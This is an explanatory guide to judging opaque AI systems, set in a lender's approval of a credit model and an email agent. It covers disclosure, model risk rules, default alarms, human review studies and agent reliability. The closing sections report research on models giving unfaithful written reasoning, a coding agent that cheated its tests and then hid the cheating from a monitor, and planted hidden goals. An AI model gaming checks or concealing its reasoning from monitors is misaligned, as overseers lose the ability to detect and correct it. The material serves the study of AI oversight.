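| The supplier withholds | What the buyer can do instead | Should the buyer walk away? |
|---|---|---|
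| Weights and code | Test the outputs on its own past cases | Usually not |
| Error rates by group | Measure them, if it has enough cases from each group | Only if it can't measure them |
| Training data sources | Test on cases newer than the model, which the developers can't have used | If it has no such cases, or suspects that the data are unlawful |
| Notice of updates | Rerun a fixed set of cases every week | Yes, unless the contract fixes the version |
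| What the score predicts | Very little | Yes |
| Personal data that the supplier adds | Very little | Yes, because nobody could correct mistakes in them |
| Permission to test or audit | Nothing | Yes |

The weekly rerun takes little work. If an update changes 1% of outputs, a set of 300 varied cases has about a 95% chance of including at least one that changes. But the rerun is a poor substitute for advance notice, because staff would discover the update only after the new version had made decisions about real people.

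A supplier with a real secret to protect can let an independent auditor inspect the model under a confidentiality agreement and report whether the documentation is accurate. In the COMPAS dispute, an auditor could have checked the age equation in an afternoon. If a supplier refuses such an audit, the buyer has to answer for claims that nobody outside the company has checked, and should cancel the purchase if a false claim could seriously harm someone.

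### The EU documentation form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the AI Act, includes a standard form for part of the documentation. Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, use it to record a model's release date, design, licence, intended uses, training process, data sources and energy use. They must keep each version of the completed form for ten years after the model goes on the market.

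The form's best feature is that it names the recipients of every item. Some items go to *downstream providers*, the companies that build the model into their own systems. Others go only to national authorities or the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, and only when the AI Office requests them and gives a legal basis. The recipients must protect trade secrets. A downstream provider can also request further information it needs to understand the model's abilities and limits, and the developer should normally reply within 14 days.

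The form has no field for error rates, so a bank could not use it to judge whether a model is good enough for its purposes. The recommended lengths are also short: 20 words on the model's architecture, 400 on the training process and 200 on the reasons for the main training decisions. The two training descriptions go to the authorities and not to downstream providers, so the bank would have to request them.

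Developers don't have to publish any of the form, though the code encourages them to consider doing so. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* objects to this and recommends public reporting. Signing the code is also voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. All of these companies must still meet any legal duties that apply to their models.

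### What model developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what the public can learn about such models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses its largest sources of licensed data.

| Companies | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
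| IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs | 78 on average |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | 36 on average |
| Mistral, Midjourney and xAI | 15 on average |
| xAI and Midjourney | 14 each |
| All 13 | about 41 on average |

The average was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote the indicators and added companies. But some companies clearly disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to collect.

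IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. The index awards points for publishing test results whether or not they are good, so the score is not evidence that IBM's models are more accurate than other companies' models.

Publishing a model's weights also doesn't reliably indicate openness about everything else. Among companies with open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A bank could download a model from the second group, run it on its own computers, and still not know what data the developers trained it on.

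### How disclosure fails

A company can disclose a great deal about a system without helping readers judge it, sometimes because they can't check the claims. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of their models but often leave out the details outsiders would need to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Such overlap can badly inflate results, as it did for the model that recognised patients from their eye photographs.

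In other cases the documents are accurate but useless to the people who receive them. If the lender gives loan officers a 90-page technical file, few will find the line about self-employed applicants. The lender can test this by giving ten officers the file and a stack of applications, and asking which estimates to distrust. If most miss the self-employed applicants, the lender should rewrite the file.

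Readers can also mistake openness for quality. Publishing a formula makes errors easier to find, but someone still has to look for them. The SAD PERSONS checklist was fully public, yet it performed barely better than chance. Rudin and colleagues, who argue strongly for transparent models in criminal justice, mention a transparent scoring system in which an error led to the release of a dangerous person, who committed a murder while on bail.

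### What disclosure costs

Suppliers' most common objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Rudin and colleagues accept that protecting a company's work encourages it to invest, and that COMPAS took years of research. But they argue that academics have built equally accurate models for criminal justice at no cost to the courts, so the public gains little from the secrecy. This argument is weaker in fields where no free model is as accurate. Even there, most of the sample record would reveal no trade secrets, since a competitor can't rebuild a model from its error rates and incident reports.

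Security is a better reason for withholding some details. Suppose a lender's software fails to spot one kind of forged payslip. Publishing that fact would help fraudsters, so the lender should tell its auditor and regulator at once, and the public after fixing the fault. It shouldn't use the same argument to hide the figures for self-employed applicants, because fraudsters don't need them.

The risk of gaming depends on the input. If applicants learn that debt counts against them and pay some off, they become safer borrowers. If they learn that "manager" scores better than "assistant" and change the job title on the form, the lender's estimate of their risk becomes less accurate. The lender can verify job titles or stop using them. It might want to do this even without disclosure, because some applicants will guess that the title matters.

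Once enough time has passed since SCHUFA published its twelve criteria, researchers could measure the effect of disclosure by comparing the default rates of people scored before publication with those of people given the same scores afterwards. If the later group defaults more often, and the economy hasn't worsened, people have probably learned to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay.

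## Approving, limiting and monitoring a system without clear reasons

The lender now has test results, explanations of known quality and a written record, and its credit committee has to decide whether staff may use the model. Banks call this process *model risk management*. People who did not build the model check it, a committee approves it for a stated use, and staff monitor it until the bank retires it. The practice developed around models that a specialist could follow on paper, so a committee that applies it to an opaque model needs a substitute for that understanding.

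It can work in five steps:

1. Rate the stakes.
2. Show that the opaque model beats the best simpler one by enough to matter.
3. List what nobody can explain about it.
4. Choose a safeguard for each item on the list.
5. Set limits on its use and name who can stop it.

The second step should come before any discussion of safeguards, because safeguards cost money and a readable model that performed as well would need fewer of them.

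### Rating the stakes

The main US guidance on the subject is the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued with two other bank regulators. It separates a model's *inherent risk*, which rises with its complexity and number of assumptions, from its *materiality*, which depends on how much business relies on the output and for what purpose. The lender's model rates high on both because its several hundred decision trees are hard to check and would decide 36,000 loans a year.

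The same guidance defines model risk by its financial consequences for the bank. A rating on that basis counts a bad loan but could overlook a wrongly refused applicant, who costs the lender only some lost interest. Canada's supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), includes effects on customers among the rating factors in its *Guideline E-23*, and the lender should do the same.

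Authorities also differ over how safeguards should affect the rating. OSFI bases the rating on a model's risk before any controls, and uses it to determine how senior the approver must be and how often reviewers re-examine the model. In its June 2026 consultation text, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, describes firms assessing risk both before and after controls.

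The Canadian approach seems safer for opaque models. Without it, a project team could lower the rating by promising that loan officers will review every refusal, and so avoid the senior committee before anyone knows whether the officers catch mistakes.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that firms have to provide the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. This is because complexity raises a model's rating, and a higher rating brings stricter requirements for documentation and validation.

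### The case against a simpler model

In testing, 5.5% of the loans defaulted. The committee expects 5.4% once loan officers take over the self-employed applications, which the model misjudged. The scorecard's rate is 6.0%, so on 36,000 loans the model would prevent 0.006 × 36,000 = 216 defaults a year. If each default costs the lender £5,000, this would save £1.08 million a year.

This is a good reason to replace the scorecard, but not to replace it with an opaque model. According to the lender's record, the best readable model would let through only about 36 more defaults a year than the trees. It would therefore prevent 180 of the 216 defaults, and the lender would be accepting an opaque model to prevent the other 36, worth £180,000.

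Even the figure of 36 fewer defaults a year is uncertain. The two models would approve mostly the same people, so the difference depends on the cases where they disagree. Suppose that in a test of 20,000 loans, each model approves 1,000 people whom the other refuses. If 80 of the trees' 1,000 default and 100 of the readable model's do, the gap is 20, which corresponds to 36 over a full year's lending. But chance could move the gap of 20 by about 25 in either direction, so the trees' true yearly effect might be anywhere from 80 fewer defaults to a handful more.

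Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors should make developers justify a complex model by comparing it with challenger models under substantially different inputs. The lender's tests should include recession conditions, which are missing from its training data.

The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that compared a new machine-learning model for its trading business with its existing non-AI model. The new model did not consistently outperform the existing one, its training data did not represent the data it would handle in use, and it was harder to assess. The bank postponed the launch and kept the old model.

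The lender's committee could reasonably do the same. If it prefers the trees, it needs a reason other than the £1.08 million, and timing might be one. Suppose the trees are ready, but the readable model is a prototype that needs another year's work before it can run in the lending software. Waiting would lead to about 216 more defaults. The committee could then approve the trees for one year while developers finish the readable model, and require new evidence for any renewal. The rest of the example assumes it does this.

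### Safeguards for the unexplained parts

"Nobody can explain the model" is too general to act on. The committee should ask the developers to write down each thing they can't account for and what could go wrong because of it. For the lender's model, the list might begin like this:

| What nobody can explain | What could go wrong | Safeguard | What the safeguard misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the trees combine the details of an unusual applicant | A wildly wrong estimate | The scorecard runs alongside, and an officer decides if the two estimates are more than ten points apart | Errors that both models make |
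| Why self-employed people default more often than predicted | Too many bad loans | Officers decide those applications | The officers' own errors |
| Which patterns would fail in a recession | Defaults rise across the whole portfolio | A monthly cap on lending, and a return to the scorecard | Loans already made |
| Whether the reasons in a refusal letter are the real ones | A false letter | Quarterly tests of the explanation method | Single false letters between tests |

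The last column shows the committee which losses it is accepting. If those losses are too large, more safeguards of the same kind won't help. The Financial Stability Board lists similar *compensating controls* for systems with limited explainability, including stricter limits on use, stress tests and closer human scrutiny. If these can't bring the risk within the firm's own limits, the firm considers a more explainable model, or one without AI, even if the alternative performs worse.

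A safeguard can also look impressive but be irrelevant. The committee would learn nothing from running the same application through the lender's model 1,000 times, because the trees are fixed and would give the same estimate each time. It would learn more from the earlier test with slightly altered copies of an application.

### The proposed explainability waiver

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors' guidelines allow this kind of approval. Firms would set an explainability standard for each use, and a model that fell short could still get an *explainability waiver*. The two main conditions are that the model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler models, and that it misses the standard by only a limited amount, given how risky the use is.

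In return, the firm would accept safeguards. It might have to monitor the model's outputs continuously and test often whether they stay consistent under varying conditions, with outside testers doing some of this testing. It might also need better data governance and more human oversight. *Circuit breakers* would halt the model automatically in extreme or unexpected situations. If a failure could seriously harm the firm or its customers, the firm would have to be ready to abandon the model as soon as anyone found a relevant flaw.

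The lender's trees would probably meet the first condition when compared with the old scorecard but not with the readable model, since chance could explain the difference between the trees and the readable model. The result therefore depends on which simpler model is used for comparison. A supervisor who adopts the idea should require comparison with the best readable model that a competent team could build, or firms will compare their new systems with whatever they were using before.

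The second condition is harder to apply because Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give no scale for measuring a shortfall. Read strictly, it would also exclude many of the models that most need a waiver, such as deep neural networks, because they fall far short of any demanding standard. A supervisor could make the condition workable by setting tasks, such as requiring staff to predict correctly how the output would change in 16 of 20 test cases.

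They are more cautious about models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold against losses. A bank gains from a low figure, and an error might stay hidden until a crisis. They suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of exposure, or with a stricter *output floor*. Under the current Basel III rules, a bank's own models can't reduce its measured risk below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives £100 million and the bank's model gives £60 million, the bank must use £72.5 million. A floor of 85% for opaque models would raise this to £85 million, so the bank would gain less from using one.

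The International Association of Insurance Supervisors offered a wider range of options in July 2025, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise. An insurer could:

- use only simple, explainable systems
- use complex systems only to challenge and fine-tune traditional models
- deploy a complex system only together with explanation tools such as Shapley values or LIME, whose limits it recognises
- switch to a simpler model where the risks are high or the tools are weak
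- for a system too complex to explain adequately, adopt and document other measures, such as guardrails and human oversight.

The second option, which deserves more attention than it gets, is to keep the scorecard for decisions and use the trees only to flag doubtful approvals. On the figures from the earlier comparison, the trees would flag about 4,000 of the lender's 36,000 borrowers a year, including 560 who default. Officers would review about 330 files a month, and the lender would not refuse any applicant on the opaque model's estimate alone. The gain depends on whether officers can tell the 560 who would default from the other 3,440.

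### What supervisors accept

None of this binds anyone yet, so the committee also has to look at what its own supervisor accepts.

| | United States, SR 26-2 | Canada, Guideline E-23 | United Arab Emirates, 2022 standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Non-binding, mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets | Expectations for all federally regulated financial institutions from 1 May 2027 | Central bank standards on managing models |
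| A model that nobody can fully explain | Interpretability measures or benchmarking may be more practical than a review of the theory | Approval is possible with mitigants or a justification | Its methodology must be clear to all stakeholders |
| A bought-in model | The bank should develop an understanding of it and monitor it | The firm rates and governs it like its other models | Unfit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it |

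On 17 April 2026, the US guidance SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, a letter banks had used since 2011. Reviewers still assess a model's *conceptual soundness*, meaning whether its design makes sense. But the Federal Reserve accepts that, for some models, examining the theory may be less practical than using interpretability measures or *benchmarking*, which compares a model with others.

Benchmarking helps a bank whose model has no theory to examine, but it is a weak substitute when both models learned from the same records. In the pneumonia project, for example, the neural network and logistic regression would probably have agreed about asthma, and using either to guide treatment would have been dangerous.

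SR 26-2 is also lenient. A bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, though regulators can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. An urgent business need can justify using a model before validation is complete, with limits on use or closer monitoring in the meantime. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, and each bank has to work out suitable controls for them.

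Guideline E-23 covers every type of model and, according to OSFI's *Backgrounder*, prohibits no particular approach. OSFI added guidance on explainability after firms asked for more during consultation. The approval rule resembles the proposed waiver but is looser. A model with known weaknesses may go into use if compensating safeguards are in place, *or* if the people responsible justify using it anyway. A committee could therefore approve an opaque model with a good argument and no safeguards. It would be wiser to require both a justification and safeguards.

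The United Arab Emirates has the strictest rule. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that a firm there must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose if it does not fully understand the model. They also cite a UK survey in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because these came from outside suppliers. A supervisor who applied the UAE rule literally would exclude many such systems. This would protect firms from secretive suppliers, but it would also exclude a well-tested scan reader that nobody fully understands. Japan's regulator instead accepts that firms may have to validate a third-party model on the best information available.

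### The lender's approval

The committee's decision might read as follows, with invented details:

> The trees may decide applications for personal loans under £15,000 until 1 March next year. Loan officers will decide applications from self-employed people and any case in which the trees and the scorecard differ by more than ten points. The lender will make no more than 3,000 of these loans a month. The scorecard will stay in working order, and each quarter staff will practise switching back to it. The head of credit risk, the complaints manager or the duty manager in operations can each stop the model without asking anyone, but only this committee can restart it.

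Giving the power to several people matters because the head of credit risk approved the model and may be slow to admit that it has failed. The Federal Reserve says the people who challenge a model need expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about change. The Financial Stability Board similarly wants monitoring staff who did not take part in the design.

Stopping a system should also do little harm. OSFI expects firms to plan for a model's failure and to keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback. If the lender went back to the scorecard for a month when the trees were sound, it would have about 18 more defaults (180 instead of 162). If it left the trees running for a month when their true default rate had reached 8%, it would have 60 more than with the scorecard. Three needless stops would therefore add fewer defaults than one justified stop would prevent. If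 the lender had dismantled the scorecard, stopping the trees would mean no lending at all, and managers would put it off.

### An alarm for defaults

Staff need to know in advance which results should make them act. With 3,000 loans in a month and a default rate of 5.4%, the lender expects 3,000 × 0.054 = 162 defaults within 24 months. The actual number will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(3,000 × 0.054 × 0.946), or about 12.4. Three standard deviations above 162 is about 199 defaults, or 6.6% of the month's loans.

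If the model performs as expected and borrowers default independently, chance alone will produce 199 or more defaults in about one month in 500. Borrowers don't default quite independently, since a factory closure can affect hundreds at once, so alarms will be more frequent. The economy will cause some of them. Staff can test for this by checking the scorecard's predictions for the same loans. If the scorecard was wrong by a similar amount, the trees are probably not the main cause.

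The monthly alarm detects a sudden failure but misses a slow decline. The lender should therefore also count the defaults among each year's loans. It expects 1,944 of 36,000 loans to default, so an alarm set three standard deviations above that would go off at about 2,073.

| True default rate | Expected defaults per 3,000 loans | Chance that one month's loans trigger the alarm | Chance that a year's loans do |
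|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 162 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| 6.0% | 180 | 8% | 97% |
| 7.0% | 210 | 79% | Over 99% |
| 8.0% | 240 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

At 6.0%, the trees would be no better than the old scorecard, and the lender would gain nothing from using an opaque model. But any one month's results would probably look normal, so a committee that saw only the monthly alarm could keep renewing its approval.

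### Signals that arrive sooner

The calculation has a serious practical weakness. Borrowers can take up to 24 months to default, so the results for the first month's loans are complete only two years after launch, a year after the approval expires. When the approval expires, the lender will have made 36,000 loans. If the true default rate were 8%, about 940 more of those loans would default than the committee expected, and the alarm would not yet have sounded.

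The same arithmetic works on younger loans if the lender knows from past lending what to expect. Suppose half of all defaults usually happen by the twelfth month, and that 1.5% of borrowers miss a payment in their first three months.

| Signal for one month's 3,000 loans | Expected | Alarm | Months until known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the first three months | 45 | 65 | 3 |
| Defaulted within 12 months | 81 | 108 | 12 |
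| Defaulted within 24 months | 162 | 199 | 24 |

Early missed payments are a weaker signal, because some borrowers set up their bank transfers late. The lender should check its old loans to see how often a bad third month was followed by a bad second year. If the link is weak, the lender can use the early count as a reason to investigate rather than to stop.

None of these signals reveals people whom the model wrongly refused, because someone who gets no loan can't default on it. Only a check on inputs or decisions could have caught the incident in the lender's record, when debts for 212 applicants arrived in pence instead of pounds. If the lender normally refuses 30% of applicants, it would expect about 64 refusals among 212, and an alarm set at three standard deviations above that would sound at 84. The 61 wrongful refusals brought the total to about 125. A program could have raised the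 alarm that afternoon, and a simpler check on the typical size of debts would have caught the error within minutes.

Some of these checks can stop the system automatically. A hundredfold jump in recorded debts is almost certainly a fault, so a circuit breaker can send new applications to the scorecard at once. A rise in early missed payments needs interpretation, so a person should decide whether to stop the system.

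### Whether human review catches mistakes

Nearly every framework includes human oversight among its safeguards. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For credit assessment, both articles apply from December 2027.

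These rules let a loan officer reject a bad estimate, but the officer still has to notice that it is bad. Explanations should in theory help with that, though experiments have mostly been disappointing.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and co-authors ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw how the model weighted each feature, and others saw only its predictions. People who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake on an unusual apartment, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

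Sarah Jabbour and co-authors (2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73% of cases correctly. A sound AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with heat maps of the patient's X-ray. A deliberately biased model, which for example overrated the chance of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps reduced the loss to 9.1 points, but that difference could have been due to chance. On these figures, AI advice with heat maps would lower accuracy overall if more than about a third of it came from the biased model.

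Both studies are now old, and heat maps are a crude form of explanation, but newer work has not removed the problem. In *Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024), 220 doctors received AI advice on chest X-rays. Some saw the relevant part of the image highlighted, and others saw similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was right, 92.8% of diagnoses were correct with highlighting, against 85.3% with similar images. Highlighting was the more persuasive explanation, but it did not protect doctors from wrong advice, with 23.6% of diagnoses correct against 26.1%.

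Training users may not be enough to protect them from an AI system's errors. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and co-authors, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Doctors who received sound advice throughout scored about 85% on average, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%.

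*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This counts against a common line of reasoning, in which a committee approves a model because it outperforms staff and then appoints those staff to correct it.

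Most of these experiments used short tasks, and participants were not accountable for the consequences. A loan officer who knows the local employers and has time to telephone an applicant may do better than the participants did, while an officer with a queue of files and a daily target may do worse.

Financial regulators and firms voiced similar doubts during 2026, partly because newer AI systems act faster than people can read. In February, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants had told the Bank of England that traditional validation and control methods were under strain. "Human-in-the-loop" usually means that a person approves every decision. In May, executives of the Bank and the Financial Stability Board questioned this approach themselves and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more,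 according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

The Financial Stability Board's June draft still includes human approval of every decision as an option when accuracy matters more than speed. It also describes having people step in only when needed, and using AI tools to monitor a system and alert staff. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* connects these recommendations with the limits on how much people can review. Lai (2026) reports in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* that the Board's final report, published in October, contains 12 sound practices, as the draft did.

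Accountability does not remove the need for review. An executive who must answer for bad loans has good reason to fund the alarms and to use the power to stop the model, but still won't know that a particular estimate is wrong unless a person or an automated check detects it.

The Financial Stability Board wants overseers to have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene, and suggests rewarding them for the quality of their decisions. It also advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve nearly everything. But an officer may agree with the model in 99% of cases either through inattention or because the model is right that often. Firms can find out which by hiding test files with known errors in the queue, as described earlier for reviews of refusals.

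The lender receives about 4,300 applications a month. If officers spent ten minutes on each, the work would take about 720 hours, or nearly five full-time jobs, and most of that time would go on cases that the model handles well. About 500 of the applications come from self-employed people. The model is known to perform poorly for this group, and an officer can ask them for accounts or contracts that the model does not receive. Spending half an hour on each of these applications would take 250 hours.

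The lender can then check whether the officers' review reduces defaults. In testing, 8.5% of loans to self-employed people defaulted. If the rate is no lower among the loans that officers approve, the lender should stop counting their review as a safeguard.

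## Judging general-purpose models and agents

The lender's credit model only takes an application and returns a chance of default. A *general-purpose model*, such as a large language model, has no fixed task. Many organisations now run such models as *agents*, using software that lets them take actions, such as searching records or sending emails, and feeds each result back to them until the job is done.

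Suppose the lender wants an agent to deal with incomplete applications. The agent would read the file, work out which documents are missing, email the applicant, read the reply and update the record. Testing this is much harder than testing the credit model. Nobody can list the cases in advance, because an applicant may reply with a blurred payslip, a complaint or a question about their divorce. The agent may also answer the same email well one day and badly the next. A single job may take 30 actions, and if the agent opens the wrong person's file at the start, the other 29 are useless or harmful. If the supplier updates the model, last month's results will describe a system that the lender no longer uses. The US guidance SR 26-2 does not cover such systems.

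### Average success and reliability

An agent that completes 90% of its jobs can still be unreliable over repeated runs. If each run independently has a 90% chance of success, the chance of eight runs without a failure is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. To have a 95% chance of eight runs without a failure, the agent would need about a 99.4% chance of success on each run.

The word "independently" matters a great deal here. Compare two agents with the same average:

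| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of failure | Fails any job one time in ten, at random | Always completes nine kinds of job and always fails the tenth |
| Average success, if all ten kinds are equally common | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of completing a randomly chosen job eight times out of eight | 43% | 90% |
| What the lender can do about it | Check every job | Give the tenth kind to staff |

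Agent B is far more useful, but a test that runs each job once can't tell the two apart.

The same arithmetic applies within a job. If each of 30 actions has a 99% chance of being right, and the agent never corrects a mistake, it will complete the job only 74% of the time. Real agents often do better because they can recover from some mistakes, such as by repeating a failed search, but they can't undo others, such as sending an email to the wrong applicant.

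### Measuring agents apart from their accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency, robustness and predictability separately from accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its original 50 airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which earlier work had found errors.

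The consistency measure uses five attempts by each agent at each task. The score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded. Five successes score 1, while four successes and one failure score only 0.36. Five failures also score 1, so the measure means little unless it is read alongside the agent's accuracy.

To measure robustness, the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, made the agents' tools fail 20% of the time, and altered the format of the data. The score is the accuracy under the new conditions divided by the original accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% would score 0.75.

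To measure predictability, they prompted each agent to rate its confidence after finishing. *Calibration* is how well the ratings match actual success rates, and *discrimination* is how well they separate successes from failures. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every job and succeeds in 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help staff decide which jobs to check.

Across two years of releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Consistency was low for every model, and agents often failed tasks they had completed on another attempt. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to do a task.

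Most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the request. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. The lender therefore can't assume that an agent's low-confidence jobs are the ones that need checking, and has to measure this on its own work.

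Rabanser and colleagues kept rule-breaking out of the overall score, because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. Recent models broke fewer rules. The most common violation for all of them was a wrong charge or refund. (Another language model did the judging, so some of these counts may be off.)

The study covers two sets of tasks and one software setup for each, and suppliers have since released stronger models. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) also warns that rankings of agents shift with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. The published scores are therefore a poor basis for choosing a supplier, but the procedure is worth copying. The lender could take 100 old applications, run each five times, reword the instructions and see what changes.

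### The reasons a model writes down

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. If this reasoning were faithful, the lender would have an explanation of every action without further work.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and co-authors at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it or hidden data that appeared to give it away. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the cause, so a faithful account would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

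The researchers then trained models in six settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. In the main experiment, unfaithful passages tended to be longer than faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Both models are old, but the design still works on any model that shows its reasoning. If an agent recommends refusing an application and gives low income as the written reason, staff can remove some other detail, such as a previous officer's rude note in the file, and rerun the agent several times. If the recommendation usually changes, the note mattered and the stated reason was at best incomplete.

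Written reasoning is more useful for catching misconduct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI, describes a coding agent that had learned to cheat on its tests. A second model caught 95% of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the agent's actions. But when the researchers trained the agent too strongly to avoid this monitor's flags, it kept cheating and stopped writing about it. A buyer should therefore ask whether the supplier's training rewarded or penalized the model for what it wrote in its reasoning.

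These results can be reconciled, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down but probably can't plan a long piece of work that way. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda suggests that a model working at the limit of its ability needs written steps to do the computation, so important information is likely to appear in them. Scott Emmons and co-authors at Google DeepMind found support for this in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). On tasks hard enough to need written reasoning, models hid their intentions only with substantial help, such as detailed strategies written by people.

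However, models can do more and more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A suspicious passage in a model's written reasoning is still a good reason to stop a job and investigate, but innocent-looking reasoning is becoming weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

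### Tracing the computation inside

SHAP and LIME, the methods described earlier, work from a model's inputs and outputs. Some researchers instead examine the numbers that a model computes in between. In outline, they:

1. find patterns in those numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts
2. estimate how strongly each pattern affects later ones and the output
3. suppress or swap a pattern and check that the output changes as predicted.

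*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt called for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern for Texas became active before the model produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for California, the model produced "Sacramento". This is much better evidence than a heat map because the swap could have failed to change the answer as expected.

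The study also found that the model described its own arithmetic incorrectly. The model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but its explanation described carrying the one, the method that schools teach. The researchers got satisfying results from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Later tools are quicker to apply. One is the Jacobian lens, which lists the concepts that a model represents at a middle layer. It uses *Jacobians*, tables of how much each output number would change if an internal number changed slightly, averaged over many positions in many texts. Some positions give very noisy tables that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a refined version that groups similar positions and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. It brought out the intermediate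 steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the result like something a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

People disagree about whether any of this can support a claim that a model is safe. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that opacity keeps AI out of uses where a few errors would be very harmful and leaves developers unable to rule out dangers they haven't yet seen. He wanted methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in a model. He cited an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that succeeded could also study the training data, which the fourth could not, so the exercise doesn't show how well methods for examining the model's internals would have worked alone.

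The usual argument for examining a model's internals is that a deceptive model can produce whatever outputs people want to see but would find it much harder to fake its internal computation. Nanda once accepted this argument but now thinks it holds internal methods to too low a standard. These methods also make errors, and a search that finds no sign of deception may have missed it. One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run that part and leave out the rest. Another answered that, as far as they knew, no explanation so far had accounted for more than 20–50% of even the tiny part of a model it addressed.

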